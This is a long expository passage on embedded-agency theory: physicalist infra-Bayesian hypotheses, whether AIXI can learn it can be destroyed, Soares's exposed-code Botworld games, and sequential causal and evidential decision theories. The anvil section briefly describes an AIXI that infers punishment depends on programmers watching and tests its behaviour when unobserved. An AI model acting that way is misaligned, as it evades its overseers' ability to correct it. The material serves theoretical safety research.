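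A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from an outside point of view, as a joint belief about a physical history from a set $\Phi$ and a computational universe from a set $\Gamma$. Each member of $\Gamma$ assigns an output of 0 or 1 to every program, including programs that never halt. Giving those programs an output does no harm because the agent can never observe it. The belief has to link the physical history to the computational universe. For example, if a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent is uncertain about both the number on the screen and a mathematical fact, and it expects the two to agree.

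The agent then has to find itself in the world. Kosoy and Appel use an operation that they call the bridge transform:

$$\Phi\times\Gamma\;\longrightarrow\;\Phi\times 2^{\Gamma}\times\Gamma$$

The new middle term, $2^{\Gamma}$, is the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$. It records which computational facts the physical world has settled. To test whether the universe runs a program, the agent supposes first that the program outputs 0 and then that it outputs 1, and compares the physical histories it would expect in each case. If the histories are completely different, the universe runs the program. If they are the same, the agent has no reason to think so. If they partly overlap, the universe runs the program with some probability in between.

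The agent applies this test to its own source code. To determine whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own program with a red room as input. It supposes first that the program's output is to raise the left hand, and then that it is to raise the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, something in that world is running the agent in a red room, and the hypothesis predicts that experience. If the agent then sees a red room, that is evidence for the hypothesis.

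This is close to what the 2014 commenter meant, and it gives a definite answer to Yudkowsky's question about how an agent identifies its own computation in a universe. It also bears on Christiano's despair argument, because a physicalist hypothesis does not have to specify which wire the agent controls. The agent finds its own influence by looking for its program. The theory still keeps part of the old boundary between agent and world, since the source code maps a history of observations and actions to a next action. Yudkowsky's new sensor would require a different program, and so perhaps a different agent.

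Some designers would reject the theory's implication that the number of copies of an agent makes no difference. A universe that runs the agent ten times with the same input counts the same as one that runs it once. Kosoy defends this by asking how anyone would count the copies. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but it is unclear whether one server that computes every byte twice to guard against errors is one copy or two.

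A more serious problem concerns the agent's goals. Each hypothesis may describe the physical world in its own terms, so a goal about crates or particles might have no meaning in some of them. Kosoy and Appel therefore define goals by which computations the universe runs and what they output, because all hypotheses share these terms. This offers a way around ontological crises, but goals must then obey the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never make an outcome worse. If suffering is a computation in someone's brain, a designer can make the agent indifferent to it, or make it prefer that happier computations run, but cannot make it prefer that the suffering simply not occur, as most people would want.

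Kosoy thinks only some problems of embedded agency need physicalism. To study agents that read each other's source code, she would start with a more classical Cartesian setting. For self-improvement, she would start with an infra-Bayesian agent that has a computer to experiment with. She uses physicalism for problems where the prior matters, such as bridge rules, what an agent should infer from its own existence, and bargains between agents in universes that cannot communicate.

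## Whether AIXI can learn that it can be destroyed

The anvil problem began with a March 2008 blog comment in which Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later drop anvils on themselves out of curiosity, because neither can conceive of an outside event changing its own computations. Fox's wiki article *Anvil Problem* quotes this comment and a milder version that he and Roman Yampolskiy published in 2012, in which AIXI would not care that an anvil was about to fall on it.

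If AIXI were indifferent to a falling anvil, it might not step aside. It would drop one on itself only if it expected to gain by doing so, since it experiments only when the information seems likely to bring more reward than it gives up to get it. Whether AIXI would make either mistake depends on what it expects to perceive after the anvil lands.

### How many bits death costs

In one hypothetical case, a robot running AIXI has spent its whole life in a laboratory and now holds an anvil over its own processor. Two programs have correctly printed everything the robot has perceived, and their outputs match until the anvil lands. After that, one prints more views of the laboratory and the other halts. Bensinger argued in 2014 that the halting program must be longer, because a HALT instruction takes up bits and the robot has never had an experience that only a halting program could explain.

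If the instruction adds 10 bits, the halting program has $2^{-10}$, or 1/1024, of the other program's weight, and another year in the laboratory would not change this ratio.

The universal mixture includes programs that stop printing, as Bensinger acknowledged in a note to the same post. His stronger claim, that a standard Solomonoff inductor has no hypotheses in which the sequence ends, therefore isn't quite right. The serious question is how much weight these programs have when the robot is holding the anvil.

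Even a weight of about a thousandth may be enough to stop the robot. Suppose it expects 1,000 points from the rest of its life if it puts the anvil down. The laboratory program predicts the same 1,000 points after the drop, plus $g$ points for whatever the robot learns or enjoys. The halting program predicts nothing. The robot should drop the anvil only if

$$\frac{1024}{1025}\,(1000+g)>1000$$

which requires $g$ to be more than about 0.98. If the drop promises half a point, the robot expects 999.5 from it and puts the anvil down. If the drop promises 2 points, it expects 1,001 and lets go. With a 20-bit penalty, a gain of a thousandth of a point would be enough. The robot is therefore safer when it has more to lose, but Bensinger is right that it can be nearly certain of surviving and act on that.

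Programs that include strange rewards also need extra bits. A program in which dropping the anvil releases a million points might be 30 bits longer than the laboratory program. It would then add only about a thousandth of a point to the expected value of the drop, while a death program with a 10-bit penalty subtracts almost a whole point.

The 10-bit penalty is only an assumption. Suppose the robot's percepts are voltages on a camera cable, and the leading program simulates the laboratory and reads off those voltages. When the simulated anvil cuts the simulated cable, the program prints zeros without any special instruction. A program that kept printing views of the laboratory would need extra bits to specify their source, which would reverse Bensinger's ratio. This is a specific case of the earlier reply that physics should apply everywhere. But it assumes the robot has found such a program,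 and nobody has proved that it would.

### Blank percepts and falling sequences

The halting instruction may be unnecessary, because AIXI can already represent an endless blank observation with a fixed reward, which is what the anonymous specialist treated as death.

Bensinger argues that AIXI would still give too little weight to the hypothesis that its observations go blank when an anvil destroys it. For any program that predicts this, he claims, a simpler one produces the same output up to that point and then prints garbage. The garbage program is a weak rival, since it also needs an instruction to switch, and endless blanks are about as simple as output gets. A program that never switches and continues as before is a stronger rival.

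In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI, proposes making death easier to express by adding a third symbol, 2, to the 0s and 1s on the tape. The 2 would stand for death, and she would delete every program that prints anything but 2s after a 2. Rob again objects that after a life of 0s and 1s, the simplest program won't include a rule for a symbol it has never used.

Xia then asks about the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, arguing that one of the leading predictions is surely 2 followed by zeros forever. Rob first replies that the step from 2 to 0 is too mild to stand for death, which for a dualist is more like finding PINEAPPLE in a list of numbers. Xia answers that she needs only the endless zeros, and Rob concedes that a Solomonoff inductor can strongly expect an endless null output in some cases.

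He denies that a real case of death would look like this. By the time AIXI reaches a cliff, it has a long and complicated history in which every run of 0s was eventually followed by a 1 and every punishment eventually stopped. He compares AIXI to a person who, after a bizarre morning of burns and cuts while making toast, still has little reason to think that the next slice will end the universe.

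A failing battery illustrates his point. Suppose the robot's picture dims as its battery drains, from 12 to 10 to 8 and then to black, and an engineer has always recharged the battery and brought the picture back. This history supports Xia's prediction of darkness, but it also supports predicting that the picture will return. The robot can remember only the blackouts from which it woke up. To expect a permanent blackout, it would need a program that connects the picture's return to the engineer, and it would need to notice that no engineer is coming.

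### Teaching AIXI to be afraid

AIXI might not need an accurate idea of death if its rewards taught it to avoid danger. Xia suggests lowering its reward a little as it lifts the anvil, and rewarding it for backing away from a volcano. Rob grants that this could keep AIXI away from cliffs while it cures cancer. But a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the cliff's edge, where one wrong movement is fatal and no gradual drop in reward warns it beforehand.

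Rob raises three more problems. First, AIXI would learn to avoid whatever its programmers consider deadly, so it wouldn't avoid a threat they were unlikely to notice. Second, it would learn to expect small, temporary punishments. If it assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to finding 10,000 points at the bottom of the cliff, the expected gain is 10 points, and a 1-point punishment won't deter it. Third, he thinks the punishment AIXI expects might have to be about as large as all its future reward, and then avoiding that punishment might dominate everything AIXI does.

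The remaining problem is that AIXI would see the programmers' hands move toward a button before each punishment. It might correctly infer that there would be no punishment without the hands, and test this when nobody was watching.

Xia also argues that AIXI could learn to protect its body as a tool. If it found that a broken motor made its actions less effective, it could infer that a broken body would be worse. Rob replies that AIXI might expect to act in some other way once its body is gone, perhaps lifting heavier objects by telepathy without the clumsy robot in the way. He points to people who accept that brain damage impairs the mind but believe that the mind survives unharmed when the whole brain dies.

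Xia's other patches are weaker. AIXI's fixed lifetime makes it ignore rewards after a certain date, but the programmers choose that date and an accident can happen sooner. Deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards follow a sign of imminent death would require a list of everything a camera might show just before AIXI is destroyed. Xia also proposes starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears returning there if its body fails. Rob expects that AIXI would either come to fear harmless things too or eventually work out that the hell had nothing to do with anvils.

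These objections show that training AIXI by having a person control its reward with a button is unreliable. They are weaker when the reward comes from the robot's body, such as from a strain sensor in its arm, because AIXI could not avoid the penalty by waiting for its programmers to leave the room.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a definition of death already present in AIXI's mathematics. If the agent has history $h$ and takes action $a$, its estimated probability of dying in that cycle is

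$$L_\xi(ha)=1-\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)$$

The probability that a semimeasure leaves unassigned is the probability that the percept sequence ends. An AIXI agent chooses an action only after it receives a percept, so if no percept comes, it never acts again.

Death can also be defined as a "death state", in which the environment sends the same percept forever, whatever the agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to the first for an agent that maximizes reward, provided the reward in the death state is 0. They assign the probability missing under the first definition to a new death percept with reward 0, and show that this does not change the value of any policy. So an agent can take account of death without explicitly representing it, which contradicts Bensinger's strongest claim.

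The proof requires the agent to count the rewards it collects before it dies. AIXI's one-line formula doesn't do this, because its last sum includes only programs that print every percept up to the end of the agent's planned lifetime. Suppose a robot has two cycles left. One job gives it 5 points and then kills it, and another gives it 1 point in each cycle. The one-line formula excludes the program for the fatal job, so that job is worth nothing and the robot takes the safe one for 2 points. Martin and colleagues use a step-by-step definition of value, which makes the fatal job worth 5 points. Leike and Hutter had proved that the two definitions are not equivalent when the probabilities add up to less than 1.

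### Why the reward scale matters

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally leaves the ranking of an agent's options unchanged, so the agent acts the same way. Here it makes a large difference, because missing probability always counts as a reward of 0 and does not shift with the other rewards.

A hypothetical robot with ten cycles left can either keep working for 0.4 points per cycle or jump off a cliff and die at once.

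| Reward scale | Keep working | Jump | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 0 | work |
| −1 to 0, after subtracting 1 | 10 × −0.6 = −6 | 0 | jump |
| −1 to 0, with an explicit death state worth −1 per cycle | −6 | −10 | work |

Death is the worst outcome for the robot on the first scale, while no outcome can be better than death on the second. The last row shows that the work is no worse than before, and that the robot jumps only because the reward for being dead stayed the same when the scale changed.

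Martin and colleagues' proofs cover actions that cause certain, immediate death. With non-negative rewards, an agent that knows its environment avoids a fatal action whenever some other action has positive value. With strictly negative rewards, it takes a fatal action as soon as one is available. If a reward of exactly 0 is also possible, staying alive without negative rewards can be as good for the agent as dying.

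They suggest that the second result might help with safety, because a machine with negative rewards would have a motive to destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They call the proposal tentative and admit that a suicidal machine would itself be dangerous.

Both theorems concern an agent that already knows the cliff is fatal. They answer Bensinger's claim that AIXI-like agents can't reason about death, but not his doubt that AIXI would ever come to expect its own death.

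### What an agent learns by surviving

Surviving can lead AIXI to underestimate its risk of being destroyed. Suppose the true environment destroys AIXI with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and AIXI compares it with a safe environment that produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never destroys it. Each time AIXI survives, the risky hypothesis loses a tenth of its weight relative to the safe one, because it gave survival a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. If the two start with equal weight, the risky one has about half a percent of their combined weight after 50 cycles, since $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005. AIXI then estimates its risk in the next cycle at about 0.0005, although the true risk is still 0.1.

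AIXI could only get evidence for the hypothesis that its environment can kill it by dying, and then it could no longer learn. Martin and colleagues prove that in any computable environment, however dangerous, AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death approaches zero along the history it actually lives through.

The theorem applies to an agent that keeps surviving. In the example, the robot has only a half-percent chance of lasting 50 cycles, so most such robots would be dead long before they became so confident. AIXI's reasoning is still sound by its own standards. If half of all robots lived in the safe environment and half in the risky one, about 99.5% of those still running after 50 cycles would be in the safe one. The survivors in the risky environment are mistaken, but they could not have discovered this by weighing the same evidence differently.

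AIXI can keep believing that an action is fatal if it never takes that action. Suppose walking on the path is always safe and stepping off the cliff is always fatal, and AIXI starts with enough belief in the danger to stay on the path. The hypothesis that stepping off is fatal and the rival hypothesis that it is safe both predict everything AIXI sees on the path equally well, so their relative weights never change. Martin and colleagues sum this up by saying that AIXI learns it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal.

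This permanent caution resembles the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI obeys a threat and so never tests it. Here the threat is real, so AIXI is better off not testing it. But the example assumes that AIXI gave death by cliff enough weight from the start to avoid the edge. An AIXI that begins with Bensinger's thousandth might step off for a small expected gain. The 2016 theorems don't establish how much weight the universal distribution gives to death by cliff or by anvil.

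### Missing probability as ignorance

The missing probability may have little to do with death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program in the mixture might start an endless calculation while the robot is in no danger, and probability would then be missing without any death. Another program might simulate the anvil destroying the robot and then print blank percepts forever, in which case no probability would be missing.

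Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the gap as ignorance about what comes next. If two percepts have probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, the missing 0.1 could be split between them in any way. This gives a set of possible probability distributions, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent doesn't favor any of them. It values a policy by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives. The Choquet integral, which extends ordinary averages to probabilities that don't sum to one, gives the same result. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian agents choose by a similar worst-case rule.

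The choice of reading makes a large difference in one of the paper's examples. In each cycle, action 1 earns 1 point safely, while action 2 earns 2 points but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The agent weights the rewards of successive cycles by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Treatment of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
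| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Normalization | 1 | 2 |

An agent that treats the gap as death chooses action 1. One that treats it as ignorance chooses action 2, because rewards in this environment are always 1 or 2, so the lowest reward it considers possible after the gap is 1 point per cycle. Normalization removes the gap, so an agent using it sees no risk and also chooses action 2.

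Wyeth and Hutter prove that when all rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them, the ignorance reading gives the same values as the death reading. An agent on the usual scale from 0 to 1 would therefore behave the same under both. On the scale from −1 to 0, the readings differ. The robot at the cliff was attracted to death because it counted missing probability as 0 points. Under the ignorance reading, it would have to assume the worst instead, which is −1 point in every cycle after jumping. That totals −10, so it would keep working for −6.

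Wyeth and Hutter also let a designer replace rewards with a utility function over whole histories, including ones that end. The designer can then specify directly how bad it is for the agent's history to end at a given point. They prove that the agent has an optimal policy if the function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if pressing a button for the first time in cycle $t$ gives utility $1-1/t$ and never pressing it gives 0, the agent can always do better by waiting one more cycle, so no policy is optimal.

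They call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. An agent that treats every gap as the worst possible future will avoid some harmless actions. If the gap does mean death, an agent that normalizes will take some fatal actions.

### Learning from minor damage

Wyeth has proposed a way for AIXI to learn about its own destruction from damage it survives. He reports that Hutter always insisted AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, and that the two disagreed for some time before noticing they were using different definitions. AIXI's formula determines what it does after its own choices, but the formula can be extended in more than one way to histories that contain actions AIXI would not have chosen.

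The usual extension accepts the recorded actions without modeling what caused them. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a foolish friend play a video game and then takes over the controller. The new player can learn about the game from the friend's mistakes, but nothing about themselves. If engineers put an electrode in the robot's processor and the robot makes a bad move, AIXI later treats the move as the friend's. It can learn that the move was bad, but not that the electrode caused it.

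Off-policy AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It looks at its percepts and works out, from the beginning, what it would have chosen in each cycle:

$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is ordinary AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Off-policy AIXI then continues as if it had taken the actions $a^*$. Its percepts have to show it what its body really did, for example through a camera pointed at a mirror.

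Suppose AIXI would have turned left three times, but an electrode makes the robot turn right the second time. The ordinary record is left, right, left, which fits the camera pictures perfectly. Off-policy AIXI instead computes the actions it would have chosen, left, left, left, and finds that the second picture shows a right turn. The electrode was in place only during that turn. After several such tests, AIXI can learn which kinds of contact with its processor change what its body does. This makes a change to its choices resemble the crossed wire that ordinary AIXI can already learn about.

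Wyeth proves an exact version of this. Let $f$ be any rule that corrupts the agent's actions, perhaps at random, and $\mu_f$ the environment that results from applying the same corruption to the actions it receives from outside. Then

$$V_\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi}$$

The left side is the expected reward of off-policy AIXI when $f$ corrupts its choices in environment $\mu$. The right side is the expected reward of an undamaged AIXI in the altered environment. If $f$ is computable, AIXI's mixture already covers the altered environment. Wyeth concludes that off-policy AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption of its actions. But this is optimal only in AIXI's own sense, which doesn't guarantee that AIXI will avoid a fatal experiment.

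The theorem doesn't mention anvils, but Wyeth argues informally that engineers could first show AIXI how the outside world works and tamper with its processor in harmless ways. The best explanation of the resulting mismatches would be a program that applies the laws of physics to the processor too. That program would predict that crushing the processor corrupts every later action and might end all reward, so AIXI would leave the anvil alone. It could do this without believing that its choices $a^*$ depend on a processor.

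Testing AIXI with harmless damage answers Bensinger's argument about bits better than a special symbol for death does. Suppose a model of the processor takes 40 bits, and a program without one needs 5 bits to record each test's mismatch as an unexplained exception. The two programs are equally long after 8 tests, and the one with the model is 60 bits shorter after 20. Harmless damage thus gives AIXI evidence that it could not get from a year of undisturbed operation in a laboratory. AIXI still has to generalize from an electrode that somebody always removed to an anvil whose damage nobody can undo. A program that makes an exception for crushed processors fits the same tests. Wyeth expects that program to be longer, which is reasonable but unproved.

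One commenter asked what would serve as pain for AIXI, and added that early Christianity had to forbid suicide because death straight after baptism looked like a shortcut to heaven. Wyeth replied that engineers could lower AIXI's reward when its body was at risk. He also said that AIXI has no belief in heaven, since it would treat the end of its percepts as zero reward forever. He thought AIXI would expect the destruction of its body to end its percepts under some conditions, but was not sure. When the commenter objected that AIXI doesn't know what its body is, Wyeth answered that it doesn't need to, because sensors in the robot can send pain signals from the beginning and AIXI can learn what causes them.

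Another commenter doubted that humans had solved the anvil problem. People who can't feel pain poke themselves in the eye, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic. This further weakens Bensinger's argument from human caution. It also makes Wyeth's plan look optimistic, because these people know that they have bodies. Wyeth replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent with a single goal would not behave like this even without pain, although he thought a real AIXI would probably need some extra tricks.

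In a third objection, the commenter said that an approximation to AIXI could learn that damage makes it choose worse, but could not accurately predict what it would do if it were ten times as intelligent. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases. An approximation that received more computing power might look back at its earlier, worse choices, treat them as corrupted, and conclude that more computing power prevents corruption. He had tried to prove that it would, but the successive approximations might be too unstable for the argument to work.

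## Whether it matters that the world can read or rewrite the agent

An AIXI that had learned to keep anvils away from its processor would still assume that nobody outside can see what the processor is doing. In 2014 Nate Soares of MIRI described games that break this assumption. In these games, another party looks at the agent's code or the heat from its circuits and rewards the agent for what it computes as well as what it does.

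### A trade that depends on code

Soares set the Precommitment game in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots run on computers that are also part of the simulation. Each computer keeps its program in numbered registers, which other robots can read. The grid has two cells, and the game lasts five steps. The player's robot starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and a robot called Omega stands in the right cell with cargo worth $100. The player's score is the value of everything robots in the left cell hold at the end.

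Omega will put down its cargo in the third step if it is sure that its visitor will do the same. It cannot simulate a program as large as AIXItl, so it reads only the first eight registers of the visitor's computer. These must contain a routine that drops the cargo and then waits for the next step. The other registers may contain anything, and after the wait the visitor may run any program it likes. To win, the player's robot has to:

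1. move into Omega's cell
2. load the routine into its first eight registers
3. drop its own cargo while Omega drops the 100 dollars
4. switch to another program and pick up the 100 dollars
5. carry the cargo home

AIXItl never succeeds at the game, however large it is and however often it plays, although a very short program written for the game does. Soares connects AIXItl's percepts to the computer's input register and its actions to the output register. AIXItl can order the robot to drop the cargo in the third step, but the program register still contains AIXItl, so Omega refuses to trade.

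AIXItl may even have the winning program among the policies it considers. It would then copy that program's moves and expect to earn what the program would earn. This expectation comes from AIXI's mixture, which values a policy only by its actions. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any environment $\nu$ in the mixture,

$$\pi(h)=\pi'(h)\ \text{for every history}\ h\quad\Longrightarrow\quad V_\nu^{\pi}=V_\nu^{\pi'}$$

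In every environment AIXI considers, two machines that take the same actions receive the same rewards. But Omega can give one machine 100 dollars and the other nothing even if both take exactly the same actions.

AIXItl need not make any false predictions after the first few games. It can learn that Omega never trades with it, and one of its environment programs might simulate Omega reading eight registers that hold the wrong code. But none of AIXItl's actions can change those registers, so it would make the same moves under a hypothesis in which the code matters as under one in which Omega never trades with anyone.

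Soares acknowledges that it is easy to construct an environment that punishes one particular agent. He answers that Omega doesn't single out AIXItl, because it will trade with any machine that can spare eight registers for a moment. The game shows that AIXItl can lose to a shorter and faster program when both run inside the world, so Hutter's claim that AIXItl outperforms every agent within its limits doesn't extend to embodied agents. The game is weaker evidence about intelligence because, as one commenter pointed out, the winning program's author already knew how the game worked.

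### Heat as a signal

In Soares's HeatingUp game, a robot's computation affects its payoff, though no one needs to read its code. The robot can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, and Omega can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each. If the robot exploits a cooperating Omega, the robot gets 3 and Omega gets 0. If Omega defects, both get 1. To find out how to exploit Omega, the robot must do a long calculation that heats its circuits, and Omega defects whenever it detects the heat.

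The robot should therefore cooperate without much computation. AIXItl can't do this, because it works through an enormous number of programs in every cycle, whether or not the decision requires them. As a result, it always runs hot and gets 1 point, while a simpler machine gets 2.

A commenter suggested that the robot could make its temperature uninformative by running hot in every round and cooperating most of the time. If it exploits Omega at random in 40% of rounds, Omega expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, while the robot averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. This works against an Omega that wants points and can change its policy. Soares replied that his Omega has credibly committed to defecting against hot machines, and that an ideal agent should be able to win against it too.

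AIXItl would do better if the robot had a fan. AIXItl could learn that switching on the fan leads to cooperation, just as it learns what any other action does. A side effect of the agent's thinking causes lasting trouble only if it affects the reward and the agent has no action that can control it.

### Learning from the first failure

Before he published the Precommitment game, Soares sketched another game in a Botworld discussion. A robot in the right-hand cell holds a valuable item, which it will carry to the player's home cell only if a visitor's code is exactly the smallest program that never does anything. The winning strategy is to move right and turn into that program. Soares expected AIXI to find this strategy but copy only its outputs, by moving right and then doing nothing. The other robot would stay where it was because AIXI's code would be unchanged.

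A commenter replied that AIXI would learn from this. Any environment program that had predicted success from doing nothing would drop out of the mixture after the first failure. Any programs that avoid the mistaken assumption that AIXI will do as well as the machine it imitates would remain.

This is right about AIXI's beliefs, but it does not help AIXI win. If the robot has five possible moves, a three-step game allows only 125 sequences of moves. AIXI could try them all and eliminate every program that predicts success from any of them. The remaining programs would correctly predict that the other robot never moves. Some might include the true rule about the visitor's code, but AIXI would still be choosing among the same 125 sequences, because evidence can only change the weights of its hypotheses, not the actions available to it.

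The early game is also a poor test of learning, because an agent that wins by turning itself into a program that does nothing has no later rounds in which to use what it learned. The Precommitment game avoids this problem by letting the robot restore its old program after the trade.

Someone who had defended AIXI at length in the comments on Soares's later post eventually traced the obstacle to AIXI's free input. A program in the mixture may simulate the robot's whole computer, but it still takes the voltage on the output wire from the action AIXI supplies.

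### Thoughts as actions

The obvious fix is to let the agent's output change its program register. Soares objects that the result would no longer be AIXItl. It could replace itself with almost anything after one step, and nobody could be sure the replacement would still have a model of its environment, let alone one that improves with experience.

A commenter proposed a safer connection, in which AIXItl outputs a complete new program for the robot. The computer saves a copy of AIXItl, runs the new program, and then reloads the copy. The language for these programs guarantees that they finish and prevents them from touching the copy. AIXItl's formula doesn't have to change, because writing and running a program is just a complicated action.

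This design could win the Precommitment game. Omega reads only eight registers and allows any code to run after the wait, so the copy can sit in a later register until the trade is over. AIXItl could learn the required routine from experience, though this might take a very long time. The failure that Soares describes therefore depends on how engineers connect AIXItl to its robot. The design has limits, some of which the commenter admits. AIXItl does not control its backup and does not know that it can die, and an Omega that inspected every register would find the copy. The earlier game requires the visitor to consist only of the do-nothing program, which would leave no room for the copy.

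Wyeth makes a similar proposal in his January 2025 defence of AIXI. To ask how a person would do in a negotiation with exposed code, he imagines a doctor who will cure a patient's fatal illness only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. The patient would fail for most patterns, because people can't control individual neurons. At most, they could direct their attention towards certain kinds of thought. Wyeth suggests giving a practical approximation of AIXI the same ability. An inner agent would choose which calculations to run in a mental workspace and observe their results alongside its percepts from the world.

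Wyeth agrees with Soares that, special cases aside, any agent needs access to its own thoughts to succeed at such tasks, and that AIXI's ordinary actions and percepts don't provide it. He denies only that the remedy requires a new kind of theory. But under his proposal, the inner agent still can't control its own calculations. If it is an AIXItl, it searches through its programs in every cycle and heats the circuits, so it would still lose the HeatingUp game. Wyeth concedes that stopping at one inner agent is a little inelegant, but thinks it would be enough to match human performance.

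In the comments under his post, Soares had already rejected the comparison with humans. He said that humans' inability to do something is no reason to stop caring whether an ideal agent could do it. Another commenter doubted that humans are unable to do it, pointing out that a person could sit in a bath of ice water or take a sedative to prove that they weren't thinking very hard.

### How often anyone reads the code

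Wyeth's main reply is that situations like Soares's almost never arise in practice. He finds even the example of heat far-fetched, and he calls "exposed code" a serious exaggeration of what happens when people make promises or try to detect lies. He thus concedes that AIXI would fail in such situations but denies that the failure matters much. But a program is easier to read than a brain, and a company that rents out a program can inspect it whenever it likes. How rare such cases are may depend on who runs the agents and whom they deal with.

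Wyeth also argues that nobody can expose AIXI's code because no code implements AIXI. This is true, but he acknowledges that Soares mostly avoids the error by discussing AIXItl. Wyeth defends AIXI as a definition by denying that it could ever be a machine in the world. The objection then applies to the approximations, which do have code, and he accepts that the choice of approximation can matter.

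Wyeth thinks that another party studying an agent's code without running it is an engineering problem. The designers should protect the code with good security and cryptography, much as they would adapt a robot to any other feature of its surroundings. This would help against thieves and spies, but it would make things worse in the Precommitment game, because Omega will not trade with a machine whose registers it can't read.

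### Newcomb's problem

Omega rewards a machine for how it computes its actions. Decision theorists have spent much longer on a milder case, in which another party only predicts the action. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box with 1,000 dollars in it and an opaque box that contains either a million dollars or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty.

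Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, and so expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal decision theorist points out that the choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever the chance that the box is full. If that chance is one half, for example, taking both is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000.

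The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this accurate. With these sums, the evidential theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) concludes that problems with this structure are fairly common. It gives the examples of people predicting whether their spouses will be faithful and their employees honest, and adds that a predictor of an AI might have the AI's source code. The paper, which Hutter co-wrote, treats such cases as less exotic than Wyeth does.

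AIXI can cope with some predictors even though its formula contains no theory of them. Suppose AIXI plays Newcomb's problem many times, tries both choices, and sees what was in the opaque box only after choosing. A short program that reads the action and prints the matching payoff would fit the record well, even though it gets the order of events wrong. AIXI would then take one box, because this program makes the money depend on the choice. Omega's trade is harder because no pattern in AIXI's own actions and payoffs leads to the 100 dollars.

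### Sequential causal and evidential theories

Newcomb's problem is a single choice, whereas AIXI makes a long series of them. Everitt, Leike and Hutter extend both decision theories to a series of choices by an agent inside its environment. Their model adds a hidden state $s$, which may contain information about the agent that the agent itself cannot see. The state can influence both what the agent does and what it perceives. After history $h$, the causal theory gives percept $e$ the probability

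$$\sum_s\mu(s\mid h)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)$$

and the evidential theory gives it

$$\sum_s\mu(s\mid ha)\,\mu(e\mid s,ha)$$

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of the world. The two theories differ only in whether the action $a$ the agent is considering changes its belief about the hidden state. Past actions count as evidence in both.

The evidential theory has a second version, in which the agent also treats everything it would do later as evidence. In the causal theory this makes no difference, because future actions that the agent sets by its own intervention reveal nothing about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues programmed all three theories and ran them on five problems:

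| Problem | Evidential, next action | Evidential, whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | don't sign, one box | don't sign, one box | sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes |
| Kitten | don't pet | don't pet | pet |
| Kitten with a doctor | see doctor, don't pet | no doctor, don't pet | see doctor, pet |

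The contract costs 300,000 dollars and binds the agent to pay 2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent will sign if it can do so before the prediction, because the contract makes one box the better choice and the predictor will foresee this. It gets about 700,000 dollars, whereas the evidential agents get about a million without signing. The causal agent can commit itself because signing is an ordinary action with visible consequences, but AIXItl has no such action in Soares's game.

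In the version where agents can look inside the opaque box for free, the evidential agents avoid looking because once they had seen the contents, their choice would no longer be evidence about what was inside, and they would take both boxes.

The kitten problems count against the evidential theories. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also has unpleasant effects. Petting a kitten is evidence of infection but doesn't cause it, so an evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure. In the longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that takes its whole policy as evidence reasons that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor, even though its policy has no effect on whether it is infected.

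Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether it gets the most utility. By that standard, the causal theory does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential theories do badly in the kitten problem, so they conclude that neither is the final answer. A defender of the causal theory would reject the standard, arguing that the predictor rewards people for being irrational and that someone who faces an empty box does best by taking the extra 1,000 dollars. The paper cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

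Apart from this dispute, the causal theory has the further difficulty that its advice can change when a modeller moves uncertainty out of the hidden state and treats it as chance in the environment, even if every probability of actions and percepts stays the same. If there is only one possible hidden state, the causal theory always agrees with the version of the evidential theory that uses the next action. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding what belongs in the hidden state, so the causal theory still depends on someone's choice about how to divide the world.

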